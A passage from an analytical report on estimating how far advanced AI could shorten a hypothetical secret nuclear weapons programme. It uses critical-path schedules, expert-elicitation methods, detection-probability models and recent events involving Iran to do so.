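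The study also describes AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, as something developers were still working towards, but they are now in everyday use. This matters most for staffing, because an agent can take over work that a chatbot could only advise on. An expert who answered the survey with a chatbot in mind may have underestimated how many analysts AI could replace.

Bajema and Zarka would expect AI to play a much larger role given developments such as robots that can do hands-on work, AI that masters the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology, and AI that matches human knowledge in every field and begins to advance science by itself. Since 2025, AI has begun to make its own discoveries in mathematics, but that field suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, while no computer can confirm in the same way that a factory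 will work.

Better models haven't changed the facts about fissile material, so the study's conclusion probably still holds for materials and access. It seems to understate AI's effect on a programme's desk work, including analysis, planning and much of the management. Whether faster desk work shortens the whole programme depends on how long the other work had to wait for it.

No one appears to have repeated the survey with 2026 models. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners between April and July on subjects including nuclear weapons. But according to the foreword, every finding assumes that AI could be extraordinarily powerful, which a test of the Vienna study would have to examine. Most respondents were also not weapons scientists. Only 13% reported experience in the Department of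 Energy, which includes the national laboratories, compared with 47% in the Department of Defense.

It would be useful for researchers to put Bajema and Zarka's nuclear questions to as many of the original respondents as possible again, telling them exactly which AI models to assume. The researchers would ask anyone who agreed that AI could help how much time they thought it would save, and would publish the number of people who gave each answer.

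## From expert judgements to an estimate of time saved

Suppose somebody repeated the survey and the experts agreed that the advanced model would halve the time a state needs for engineering. To work out how many months that would save across the whole programme, the ministry would need to know how the stages overlap and depend on one another.

### The critical path

The critical path is the chain of dependent stages whose total length sets the earliest finishing date. *Best Practice 6* in the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide advises managers to establish this path before they judge the effect of a delay. Judging the effect of a time saving also requires knowing the path. Stages off the path have float, the time they can slip without delaying the finish.

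In an invented programme, much simpler than the isolated state's, producing the material takes 36 months. Engineering takes 24 months and runs in parallel. Once both have finished, the state needs another 12 months to integrate the results. The whole programme takes 36 + 12 = 48 months, and engineering has 12 months of float.

| What AI does | Material | Engineering | Integration | Total | Months saved |
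|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 24 | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Halves engineering | 36 | 12 | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Cuts material by a quarter | 27 | 24 | 12 | 39 | 9 |
| Halves material | 18 | 24 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| Halves both | 18 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 18 |

Halving the engineering time saves nothing, because the engineers still have to wait for the material. Cutting the time needed for the material by a quarter saves nine months. Halving it saves 12 months rather than 18, because the material is then ready six months before the engineering is finished. Saving 18 months requires halving both.

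Percentage gains on single stages therefore cannot be added up to give the total time saved. Halving both stages removes 18 months of work on material and 12 on engineering, but the bomb arrives only 18 months sooner, not 30. There is also no single right way to divide those 18 months between the stages. Halving the engineering time saves nothing if the material work still takes its original time, but saves six months if the material work has already been halved.

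Each month saved in integration shortens the programme by a month, because no other work happens during that stage. Cutting integration by a quarter saves three months, more than halving engineering does.

All of this depends on the experts putting the stages in the right order. If the last six months of engineering can't start until the material is ready, the programme takes 36 + 6 + 12 = 54 months, and halving engineering saves three months instead of none. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* recommends splitting any long activity that has an important hand-off in the middle. The ministry should get its experts to agree on the order of the stages, for which broad names are enough, before it asks them for numbers.

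### The Delphi method

In an open discussion, the most senior or talkative person can set the group's estimate. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. A facilitator then shows them the group's answers without names, and they answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The result is the mean or median of the final answers.

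*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment about nuclear weapons. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final estimates from 167 to 360.

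Experts may converge on an estimate of the time saved, but nobody has ever been able to check whether it is right. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions converged markedly in most of RAND's experiments. People may converge because they have learned something, or because they don't like being the odd one out.

The better evidence comes from questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other group methods. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. It was more accurate than a simple average of answers from people who never interact in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. But an earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured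 methods. Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, published by RAND, which had invented the method.

I think Rowe and Wright are closer to the truth because they had many more studies to draw on, though they admit that most of the experiments used students and simplified versions of the method. Students guessing facts such as the diameter of Jupiter face a different task from weapons engineers estimating a construction schedule, so the results may not carry over.

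In one of Rowe and Wright's experiments, some participants saw only the group's average between rounds, and others saw only people's reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The ministry should therefore circulate everyone's reasons, including those of people who agree, because two experts can reach the same figure by different routes. If the experts still disagree for good reasons after a few rounds, Rowe and Wright advise against further rounds to force a consensus.

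### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi that adds a conversation between two private rounds. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it.

For each quantity, such as the length of the engineering stage, the expert answers four questions in a fixed order:

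- What is the lowest plausible number of months?
- What is the highest?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest figures?

Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how things could go unusually well or badly before they settle on a best guess. An analyst then converts the ranges to a common level of confidence to make them comparable. If an expert's best guess is that AI saves six months, and she is 60% confident that the truth is between three and 12 months, the analyst stretches each side of the range by 80/60 to get an 80% range of two to 14 months. Experts choose their own level of confidence because people are less overconfident when they do so than when someone imposes one.

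The experts next see a graph of all the answers under codenames. In the discussion, the facilitator picks out contrasting estimates and asks what could make the true figure high or low. Everyone then answers again in private. The analyst combines these second answers mathematically, so the experts do not have to agree.

Hemming and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 participants and no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day. Three stages at three levels of AI make nine questions, so the ministry could ask them all in one day. It should hold back background material such as the Vienna study until after the first round, because people tend to anchor on any number they have just read.

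The ministry should also ask experts first how long the programme would take without the advanced model, then how many months the model would save. If it asked for two separate durations, an expert might say 24 to 48 months without the model and 22 to 46 with it. Those ranges overlap so much that the model would seem to make no clear difference, even if the expert were certain that it saves two months.

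The protocol has done well in tests. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had 76 people in eight groups estimate 14 things about the Great Barrier Reef that scientists would later measure, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved both. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asked 25 people to judge whether 25 findings in social science had held up when other researchers repeated the work. They got 84% right, and those who considered a wider range of reasons did better.

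These questions were easier to answer than the ministry's, because the reef has monitoring programmes with years of data, whereas few states have ever built a bomb. Averaging a group's judgements also can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. Wintle and colleagues mention another set of forecasts, about repeating cancer experiments, in which 73% of the experts' forecasts predicted success but none of the five experiments succeeded.

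The closest application to the ministry's problem concerns cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break an attack into steps, estimate the risk with little or no AI, and then use IDEA to ask how much AI changes each step. This method takes a lot of work. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a written reason. The ministry has far fewer questions to ask, and it should avoid dividing the programme into dozens of stages.

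### Weighting experts by their test results

IDEA normally counts every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

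Cooke's method scores each expert's ranges on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures whether the ranges contain the truth about as often as they should. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since a very wide one, such as one month to a century, is almost certain to contain the truth. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, so someone who gives narrow ranges that usually miss the truth gets very little weight.

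Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies with 530 experts. About three quarters of the experts failed a standard test of statistical accuracy. This is probably the paper's most important finding for readers of expert estimates, whether or not they favour weighting the experts.

In early tests, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 cases. This evidence was less convincing than it looked because, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the researchers had judged the results on the same questions they used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues later addressed this by setting the weights on 80% of the questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weighting still did better in 42 of the 49 studies.

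A harder problem is that most studies use only around a dozen test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument that ten are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a modest difference between experts would take more than 1,500 judgements. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, seven of the 20 experts each went from having no weight to having all of it, depending on which questions Cooke and colleagues left out. Related questions make the problem worse, because organisers learn less from ten questions about projects that the same recession delayed than from ten about unrelated projects. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

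The ministry would struggle to write good test questions. Its experts already know the famous dates in the history of nuclear weapons, and many of the other dates are secret. It could ask about obscure industrial projects or forthcoming AI test results, though skill at answering those questions may not carry over to judging a weapons programme. A sensible compromise is to ask a dozen such questions and publish both the weighted and the unweighted result.

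Most of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges and using them, rather than from weighting the experts by performance. In Cooke and colleagues' data, the average of the experts' middle values had a typical error 1.65 times that of the best performance-weighted method. It also had 1.46 times the error of a method that used no test scores and combined the experts' full ranges before taking the middle.

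### Five experts, two headlines

Five experts estimate that the advanced model would save 0, 0, 2, 6 and 24 months in the invented programme. The mean is 6.4 months and the median is two, so officials could honestly tell the minister that AI saves about half a year or that it saves two months, depending on which figure they use.

Rowe and Wright lean towards the median, or a mean that leaves out the extremes (here about 2.7), because one unusual answer can drag an ordinary mean a long way. But the ministry would learn more from asking how each expert got their number:

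- The historian thinks AI will make no difference to any stage, which saves nothing.
- The engineer thinks it will halve engineering, which also saves nothing.
- The former inspector thinks it will take two months off material, which saves two.
- The project manager thinks it will halve integration, which saves six.
- The AI researcher thinks it will halve every stage, which saves 24.

The historian and the engineer both estimate that AI would save no time, but for very different reasons. If material took only 20 months, the historian would still say zero, but on the engineer's view AI would save four months. The ministry should therefore collect estimates for each stage and work out the total itself.

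The list also shows that most of the gap between six months and 24 comes from material production. Suppose the AI researcher hears the others explain why production is hard to speed up, and decides that AI would halve only the time spent on engineering and integration. Her estimate would fall to six months. One person's change of mind about one stage would cut the mean from 6.4 months to 2.8 but leave the median at two.

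Similarly, when one group estimated the density of a coral-eating starfish on the Great Barrier Reef, its mean in the first round was 10.16, even though all but one member had said 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

The outlier may be right. If the AI researcher has a good reason to expect faster production and sticks to her estimate, a median of two months hides the possibility a government would most want to know about. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing every expert's final estimate alongside the combined one. To show the minister what to ask about next, the ministry could write: "Four of five experts expect a saving of between zero and six months. The fifth expects 24, because she thinks AI would halve the time needed to produce material."

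Averaging experts' ranges can misrepresent their views. Suppose one expert says AI will save between zero and one month, and another says between 10 and 11. Averaging the low ends and the high ends gives five to six months, which both experts think is wrong. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and rather severe mistake. IDEA studies usually average ranges this way, though Hemming and colleagues accept that the evidence against it is growing. The method is harmless on a graph used for discussion, but for the final result the ministry should keep both possibilities and say that the saving is probably either about half a month or about ten and a half months.

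### Running the programme thousands of times

So far each stage of the invented programme has had a single length. Suppose instead that material could take 30, 36 or 48 months and engineering 18, 24 or 42, all equally likely, with integration still at 12. That gives nine combinations. The total for each is the longer of the two parallel stages plus 12 months.

The average is 52 months, not 48. The state finishes within 48 months in only four of the nine combinations, because both stages have to go reasonably well. A schedule built from everybody's best guess will usually be too short. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives a similar example from construction. If two parallel jobs each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%, and with a third such job, the chance that all three do is 22%.

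If AI halves the time engineering takes, it makes no difference in seven of the nine combinations, as before. In the other two, engineering would have been very late, and AI saves six months in one and 12 in the other. The average saving across all nine is two months. Because the critical path is uncertain, speeding up a stage that seems not to matter can still save time on average.

A Monte Carlo simulation does the same sum with the experts' full ranges. It picks a length for each stage at random from those ranges, works out the finishing date, and repeats this thousands of times. The ministry can then see what share of runs finish by any given date. Each run should use the same random draws with and without AI, so that the difference between the two dates comes from AI alone.

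The calculation also has to account for which delays tend to occur together. If a shortage of money would delay both material and engineering, a delay in one makes a delay in the other more likely. Suppose that in the invented programme the two stages are always both short, both medium or both long. Material is then always the slower stage, and AI's average saving of two months disappears.

Each expert's opinions are also correlated. Someone who expects AI to transform engineering probably expects it to help a lot with integration too. Murray and colleagues handle this by picking one expert at random for each run and using only that person's estimates. The ministry could do the same, which would keep the AI researcher's estimates separate from the historian's and avoid a mixture that neither of them believes in.

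A hospital project offers one check on this method. GAO simulated the building of a veterans' hospital in Las Vegas, using interviews with 14 experts and a schedule of 6,098 activities. The official finishing date was 29 August 2011, which GAO judged very unlikely. Its simulation gave an even chance of finishing by 1 March 2012. The government accepted the building on 14 December 2011, and the simulation had put the chance of finishing by then at 5% to 10%. GAO was right that the plan was unrealistic but somewhat too pessimistic about the delay. It describes such results as inputs to management rather than forecasts, partly because managers who see them can act to reduce delays. Experts also have far more past projects to draw on for hospitals than for nuclear weapons programmes.

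### Finding the assumption that matters most

Sensitivity analysis means changing one assumption at a time to see how much the answer changes. In the earlier example with single figures, the experts might agree that AI will halve the time needed for engineering but disagree about material and integration, where their estimates of the saving range from nothing to a quarter.

Varying the estimate for material across that range changes the total saving from zero to nine months, while varying the estimate for integration changes it from zero to three. The ministry should therefore spend its remaining time and money on the estimate for material. If the experts also disagreed about whether AI would halve engineering time or leave it unchanged, the ministry would not need to resolve the disagreement, because the answer does not affect the total when the other stages stay the same.

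However, if AI had already halved the time needed for material, faster engineering would save six months. Changing one assumption at a time misses such combinations, so analysts should also change the most important assumptions in pairs.

The analysts can use the same technique to find which disagreement is worth resolving. They can rerun the estimate using the historian's figure for material instead of the AI researcher's, then do the same for each of the other stages. Murray and colleagues recommend this method for finding the disagreement that most affects the estimate, which may not be the one the experts argued about longest.

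### Signs of a bad estimate

If a report said that AI could cut the time to a bomb by 40%, readers would need the baseline to convert that into months. A 40% cut would save about 19 months for the invented programme and four years for one that takes a decade. Readers also need to know which AI the baseline includes, since some studies, such as Murray and colleagues', use a baseline with little or no AI.

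A 40% figure may also come from averaging the gains on each stage, as if the stages were independent. The same assumption can distort the estimated chance of success. If each of three stages has an 80% chance of success, multiplying gives 51%. But if all three depend mainly on whether the leadership stays committed, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the true figure could be as high as 80%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge simplifications of this kind in their model, which does not account for more attackers trying when success becomes more likely.

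Another bad sign is a single figure with no range, or a vague word like "significantly", because nobody can prove an estimate worded that way wrong. Narrow ranges are also suspect, because many of Cooke's experts failed the test of accuracy. Murray and colleagues warn that their ranges probably understate the most extreme outcomes.

Finally, many estimates leave out delays and failures. GAO looked at a schedule for a US Coast Guard ship that had 3,920 activities still to complete, and the managers had listed only one risk. The milestone that worried the shipbuilder most had 57 strands of work leading into it and was already five days late. A secret weapons programme can go wrong in more ways than a shipbuilding programme, even without the risk of discovery. The ministry should count the simulated programmes that never finish and include the pauses that AI can't shorten. If AI saves nine months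 in a 48-month programme, it saves 19% of the time. If the leaders also stop work for two years while they argue about whether to continue, the same nine months is only 12.5% of the time.

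## Adding detection and the response of other states

The estimates so far leave out the chance of detection from abroad. Foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors look for secret programmes, and they can use AI too. If they find one, other governments may try to stop it. So a programme that AI speeds up is not necessarily more likely to produce a bomb.

### How long a programme stays hidden

Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that a foreign government discovers the programme, and so a 97% chance that none does. The invented programme takes 48 months, so its chance of finishing undetected is 0.97⁴⁸, or about 23%. If AI shortens the programme to 39 months, that chance rises to about 30%.

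If foreign agencies also use AI and the monthly chance of discovery rises to 4%, the 39-month programme has only a 20% chance of staying hidden, so the state is worse off than when neither side had AI. A rise to about 3.7% would cancel the benefit of finishing nine months sooner.

Secrecy can matter more than speed. If AI saved no time but lowered the monthly chance of discovery from 3% to 2%, the 48-month programme would have a 38% chance of staying hidden throughout.

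A real programme is easier to notice at some stages than at others, so the effect of AI on detection depends on which months it removes. Removing nine months makes the programme 1.1 times as likely to stay hidden if the chance of discovery in each of those months is 1%, and almost 1.6 times as likely if it is 5%. A state in a hurry may also attract more attention each month.

Discovery does not necessarily end a programme. If other governments stop half of the programmes they discover, and the rest succeed, the chance of a bomb is 62% for the slow programme, 65% for the faster one and 60% for the faster one under better surveillance. The ministry may learn more by studying what foreign governments would do than by refining its estimate of the months saved.

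### AI in safeguards

The clearest gains so far are in reviewing video. Euratom inspectors, who check nuclear material across the European Union, have to go through thousands of hours of footage from nuclear sites. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (Joint Research Centre, 2026) describes a new tool that cut the number of events inspectors had to review by hand from 700 to 11 in one six-month period. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, developed the tool and says it still catches everything that matters.

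The cameras are at declared sites, so the tool cannot find a secret plant. It may help indirectly by giving inspectors more time for other work. Finding undeclared activity depends more on satellite images, trade records and public documents, where the results are mixed. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* mentions an attempt to use machine learning to find signs of weapons programmes in news articles. The attempt missed known cases, but it used software from 2021 or earlier, so current models might well do better.

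In January 2025 the IAEA invited 30 outside AI experts to a workshop. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2025), says that AI helps staff prioritise public information and review footage, but that it cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state's compliance. Better models alone will not remove this limit, because governments have to trust the conclusion and may have to act on it.

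Allison and Herzog argue that detection tends to improve in bursts after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to an agreement giving inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Between crises, useful tools may go unused for years while governments argue about sovereignty, secrecy and testing. Commercial AI, by contrast, improves continuously, even when no one is thinking about nuclear weapons. Their model is based on this difference in pace.

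### The Allison–Herzog model

Allison and Herzog divide the relevant technologies into two groups. Proliferation-enabling technologies, such as AI, 3D printing and simulation software, help a state build a weapon or hide the work. Detection-enhancing technologies, such as satellites, sensors and software that combines data, help others find it. Many tools could belong to either group, depending on who uses them.

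Each group gets a score that changes over time, *P*(*t*) for proliferation and *D*(*t*) for detection. The difference is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

In 2025, *P* is 20 and *D* is 50, so the index starts at −30, which means detection has the advantage. When the index is above zero, the state hiding a programme has the advantage.

*P* follows an S-shaped curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off at 120:

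*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5*e*^(−*gt*))

Here *t* is in years, and a larger *g* means faster growth. *D* rises in steps as governments introduce better equipment. The index determines the probability of detecting an attempt:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + *e*^(*κ* × RAI))

The 0.1 is a floor, since there is always some chance of being caught. *κ* sets how sharply the odds change and is normally 0.4. When detection leads by ten points, it catches 98% of attempts, and when it trails by ten, it catches only 12%. (Another version of this formula in the article has a sign the wrong way round, which would make detection more likely as it fell behind.)

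Finally, the model assumes that states worldwide begin secret weapons programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection, and adding up the results over ten years, gives the expected number of undetected attempts, *R*. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − *e*^(−*R*).

Allison and Herzog consider three rates of AI growth. The capability of technologies that help a proliferator doubles about every 36 months under Limited AI, every 25 months under Disruptive AI, and every seven months under Transformative AI. Growth slows as *P* approaches its ceiling.

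They combine these with two paths for detection. On the ordinary path, *D* gains five points in year 3 and four in year 7, reaching 59. On the other, which they call a "moonshot", governments invest heavily and early. *D* gains 12 points in year 1 and ten in each of years 3 and 6, reaching 82, and *κ* rises to 0.6.

They also run each combination with what they call opportunism. Once hiding is clearly ahead, more states are tempted to try, and the rate of attempts can rise to as much as four times its starting level. The expected numbers of undetected attempts in ten years are:

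| AI growth | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, opportunism | Moonshot, opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The chance of at least one undetected attempt ranges from almost zero for Limited AI with a moonshot to 76% for Transformative AI with ordinary detection and opportunism.

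Allison and Herzog infer a "strategic fork" from these results. Heavy investment in detection can contain the risk if AI grows moderately, but if AI grows very fast, better detection is not enough, and governments need to restrict the technology itself or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

The table counts attempts rather than bombs. The model leaves out how long a programme takes, so the ministry cannot use it to test the effect of the nine months that AI saved. The monthly calculation above includes the length of a programme but leaves out the competition between technologies, so the model and the calculation are useful together.

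### Which inputs are measured

The rate of attempts has the best historical support. Allison and Herzog count four secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. They also get a rate of 0.05 by assuming that each of roughly ten capable states has a 0.5% chance of starting a programme in any year. But the historical count can't include programmes that were never found, which are the ones the model is about.

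The growth rates are taken from trends in other technologies. The slowest matches the spread of 3D printing, the middle one is based on computer chips and the 25 months between two OpenAI models, and the fastest is based on how quickly some AI capabilities have been doubling. None of these trends measures how well a state can hide a weapons programme. The slope of the detection curve is meant to match the inspectors' target of about 90% detection for significant diversions of material, which is not a measure of how often they have detected them.

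The starting scores, the ceiling of 120, the detection floor and the size of each upgrade are assumptions. Allison and Herzog say their figures for opportunism rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". They have published a browser version of the model so that readers can try other values.

Their sensitivity tests vary six assumptions, one at a time. The size of the opportunism effect, which is a guess about politics, matters most. Raising it from the lowest value they tried to the highest more than doubles the risk in the fastest scenario. Lowering the detection floor from 25% to 5% raises the risk by about a quarter. The ceiling and the point at which opportunism begins can each shift the risk by roughly 40% over their full ranges, while the slopes hardly matter.

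Under the article's formula, raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% lowers the maximum share of attempts that escape detection from 90% to 85%, which reduces the risk in the fastest scenarios by about 6%. The main text's claim that this change halves the risk cannot be right.

### Testing the strategic fork

Without opportunism, the results depend almost entirely on how many years hiding is ahead of detection. Each of those years adds about 0.045 to the expected number of undetected attempts, because there are 0.05 attempts and 90% of them escape. The moonshot works by postponing the year when hiding takes the lead:

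| AI growth | Hiding leads from, ordinary detection | Hiding leads from, moonshot | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Year 6.3 | Year 10.3 | 4 years |
| Disruptive | Year 4.4 | Year 7.2 | Nearly 3 years |
| Transformative | Year 1.1 | Year 1.4 | 4 months |

In Limited AI, the moonshot appears to remove nearly all the risk because the model stops at year 10, about four months before hiding overtakes detection. If the same formulas run for 15 years, the moonshot roughly halves the expected number of undetected attempts, from 0.39 with ordinary detection to 0.21.

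The pessimistic outcome also depends on the assumption that hiding can reach 120 points while the best detectors stop at 82, so fast AI growth inevitably pushes hiding past detection. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings on hiding from 100 to 140, all above 82. With a ceiling of 80, the moonshot would cut the risk under Transformative AI from 0.39 to 0.22, compared with a fall from 0.40 to 0.39 in their results.

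AI might help detection as much as it helps hiding. If *D* grew at the same rate as *P* in Transformative AI, towards the same ceiling of 120, detection would never fall behind, and the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.13 instead of 0.40. This is probably too generous to inspectors, who need money and permission from many governments. But Perry World House argues that in military use, how fast organisations absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves. If so, weapons programmes would be slowed as well as inspectors, because they are also bureaucracies.

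When opportunism is included, the moonshot prevents 0.54 undetected attempts under Transformative AI, compared with 0.23 under Disruptive AI and 0.17 under Limited AI. Detection therefore helps most in the scenario where the article describes it as least adequate, although the remaining risk is high. Slowing AI from the Transformative rate to the Disruptive rate would reduce the risk more, from 1.44 to 0.36. But the model does not test whether any policy could achieve this, and the US restriction of June 2026 prevented foreign access to a comparable AI model for only five months.

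Recent AI progress allows a rough check of the Transformative scenario, in which hiding overtakes detection about 13 months after the 2025 starting point, or roughly now. The estimates cited earlier have the length of tasks AI can handle doubling roughly every four to six months, faster than the seven months the scenario assumes. If general AI ability translated directly into hiding ability, secret programmes would already have the advantage. There is no public sign that they do, though a well-hidden programme would not leave one.

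The model's remaining conclusion depends on technology eventually making programmes easier to hide than to find, which the model does not establish. If technology can do this, better detection delays that point, but by less when AI improves quickly. Experts in the Vienna study expected AI to change the production of fissile material least, which is a reason to suspect that technology can help hide programmes less than the model assumes.

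Montgomery is more sceptical still. He argues that inspectors and governments usually react to a new technology strongly enough to keep its net effect small. His main example is the network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Its customers struggled to use what they bought, though the network had looked certain to speed up proliferation. The purchases also gave intelligence agencies a trail to follow, and by 2000 American and British agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya. Governments tightened export controls after the network was exposed.

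Montgomery concludes that Khan's network slowed the programmes it was supposed to help. That claim may be too strong to apply to AI, because intelligence agencies could follow Khan's parts from the factory to a ship, while downloading a model involves no shipment. Agencies could still track shipments of the other things the state buys.

### How other governments respond

A government that discovers a programme can negotiate, impose sanctions, offer or threaten to withdraw protection, or use force. According to Lawfare, governments normally use non-military measures, and the rare military actions have mostly been by Israel. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) describes how the United States used its security ties in the 1970s to press South Korea not to buy a sensitive French plant and Taiwan to shut down a reactor.

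That kind of pressure works best on a state that depends on a protector. If the industrial state has a powerful ally, it might give up its programme in return for a firmer security guarantee. The isolated state has no ally to lose and already lives under sanctions, so the same measures would affect it less. If an exercise used the same rule for the effect of sanctions on both states, its results would be wrong for at least one of them.

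Governments can also respond to a programme that isn't there. RAND notes that the United States attacked Iraq in 2003 partly because of a nuclear programme that did not exist. Better AI surveillance might find more real programmes, but it could also produce more false alarms if officials trusted it too much.

The ministry can add discovery to its wargame with an ordinary die. If the monthly chance of discovery is 3%, the chance over a six-month turn is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about one in six. The referee rolls once per turn and, on a six, gives a foreign team evidence of the programme. The evidence should be ambiguous, and in some games the referee should send a false report. As in the simulation, paired games with and without the advanced AI should use the same sequence of rolls.

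### What live players add to a model

Allison and Herzog deliberately leave out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. A live game can include them because players have to interpret others' actions and decide how to respond. Iran's experience between 2023 and 2025, as described in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, shows why it matters to include them.

Iranian officials gave inconsistent accounts of what would make them build a bomb. One named an attack on Iranian soil, others named a threat to the Islamic Republic's existence, and a general said that even threats against nuclear sites might be enough. Foreign governments had to guess which to believe. A Western diplomat worried in March 2024 that censuring Iran could send "a wrong signal that could trigger a miscalculation". A game can include this kind of mistake because the team playing a neighbouring state may misunderstand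 a threat, whereas in a model the designer decides what effect the threat has.

Allies may also disagree about how to respond. Britain, France and Germany wanted the IAEA's board to censure Iran, but the United States persuaded them to wait in November 2023 and again in March 2024. By June 2024 the Europeans were ready to go ahead alone, and the United States joined them partly to avoid a split. The ministry's game can't produce this kind of delay if it has a single team for "the West".

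Fear of attack affected Iran's decisions too. Early in the conflict, officials spoke openly about their ability to build a bomb, apparently expecting this to deter Israel. Later in 2024, after Iran's allies and air defences had suffered heavy losses, they made fewer public threats. But according to the article, Iran quietly stepped up research useful for a weapon. US officials did not consider this a decision to build one, but the research became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

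AI could create a similar problem even if it saved no time. If a neighbour believed that AI had shortened the isolated state's programme from 48 months to 39, it might attack sooner. The isolated state might expect this and rush. To study this, the organisers can give the neighbour's team an exaggerated report of the state's AI in one game and an accurate report in another, while keeping the AI the same in both.

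### The strikes on Iran and the length of the delay

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Analysts still disagree about how far the attacks set back Iran's ability to build a bomb.

The first estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme varied widely. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years, while Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years". The analysts James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis thought Iran could still build a weapon within a year, according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*.

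In May 2026, Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026), citing three sources, reported that US intelligence still estimated Iran would need up to a year to build a nuclear weapon. The estimate had not changed since the previous summer, despite two further months of war in which the attackers had concentrated on conventional military targets. Before the 2025 strikes, it had been about three to six months. Newswav's *US intelligence memo says Trump's extended Iran war has done little* (2026), summarising the same reporting, says the strikes pushed the timeline back *by* nine months to a year, whereas Reuters says they pushed it back *to* up to a year. Anyone using such figures in an exercise should check whether they refer to the delay or to the time remaining.

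Others think these estimates understate the damage. In May, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the attacks had badly disrupted Iran's weaponisation work (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). David Albright, who runs the institute, called the campaign "very successful" in technical terms (Iran International, 2026, *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war*). According to the Miami Herald, he thinks the killing of leading scientists has made Iran's ability to build a weapon much more uncertain.

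People may disagree partly because they have different stages in mind. The strikes did not eliminate Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, but they killed people and destroyed facilities needed for later stages. Someone who considers material the main obstacle will estimate a shorter delay than someone thinking about weaponisation. The ministry's referees should therefore rule on the damage to each stage separately and work out the total delay from the critical path.

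### Whether the strikes changed Iran's intent

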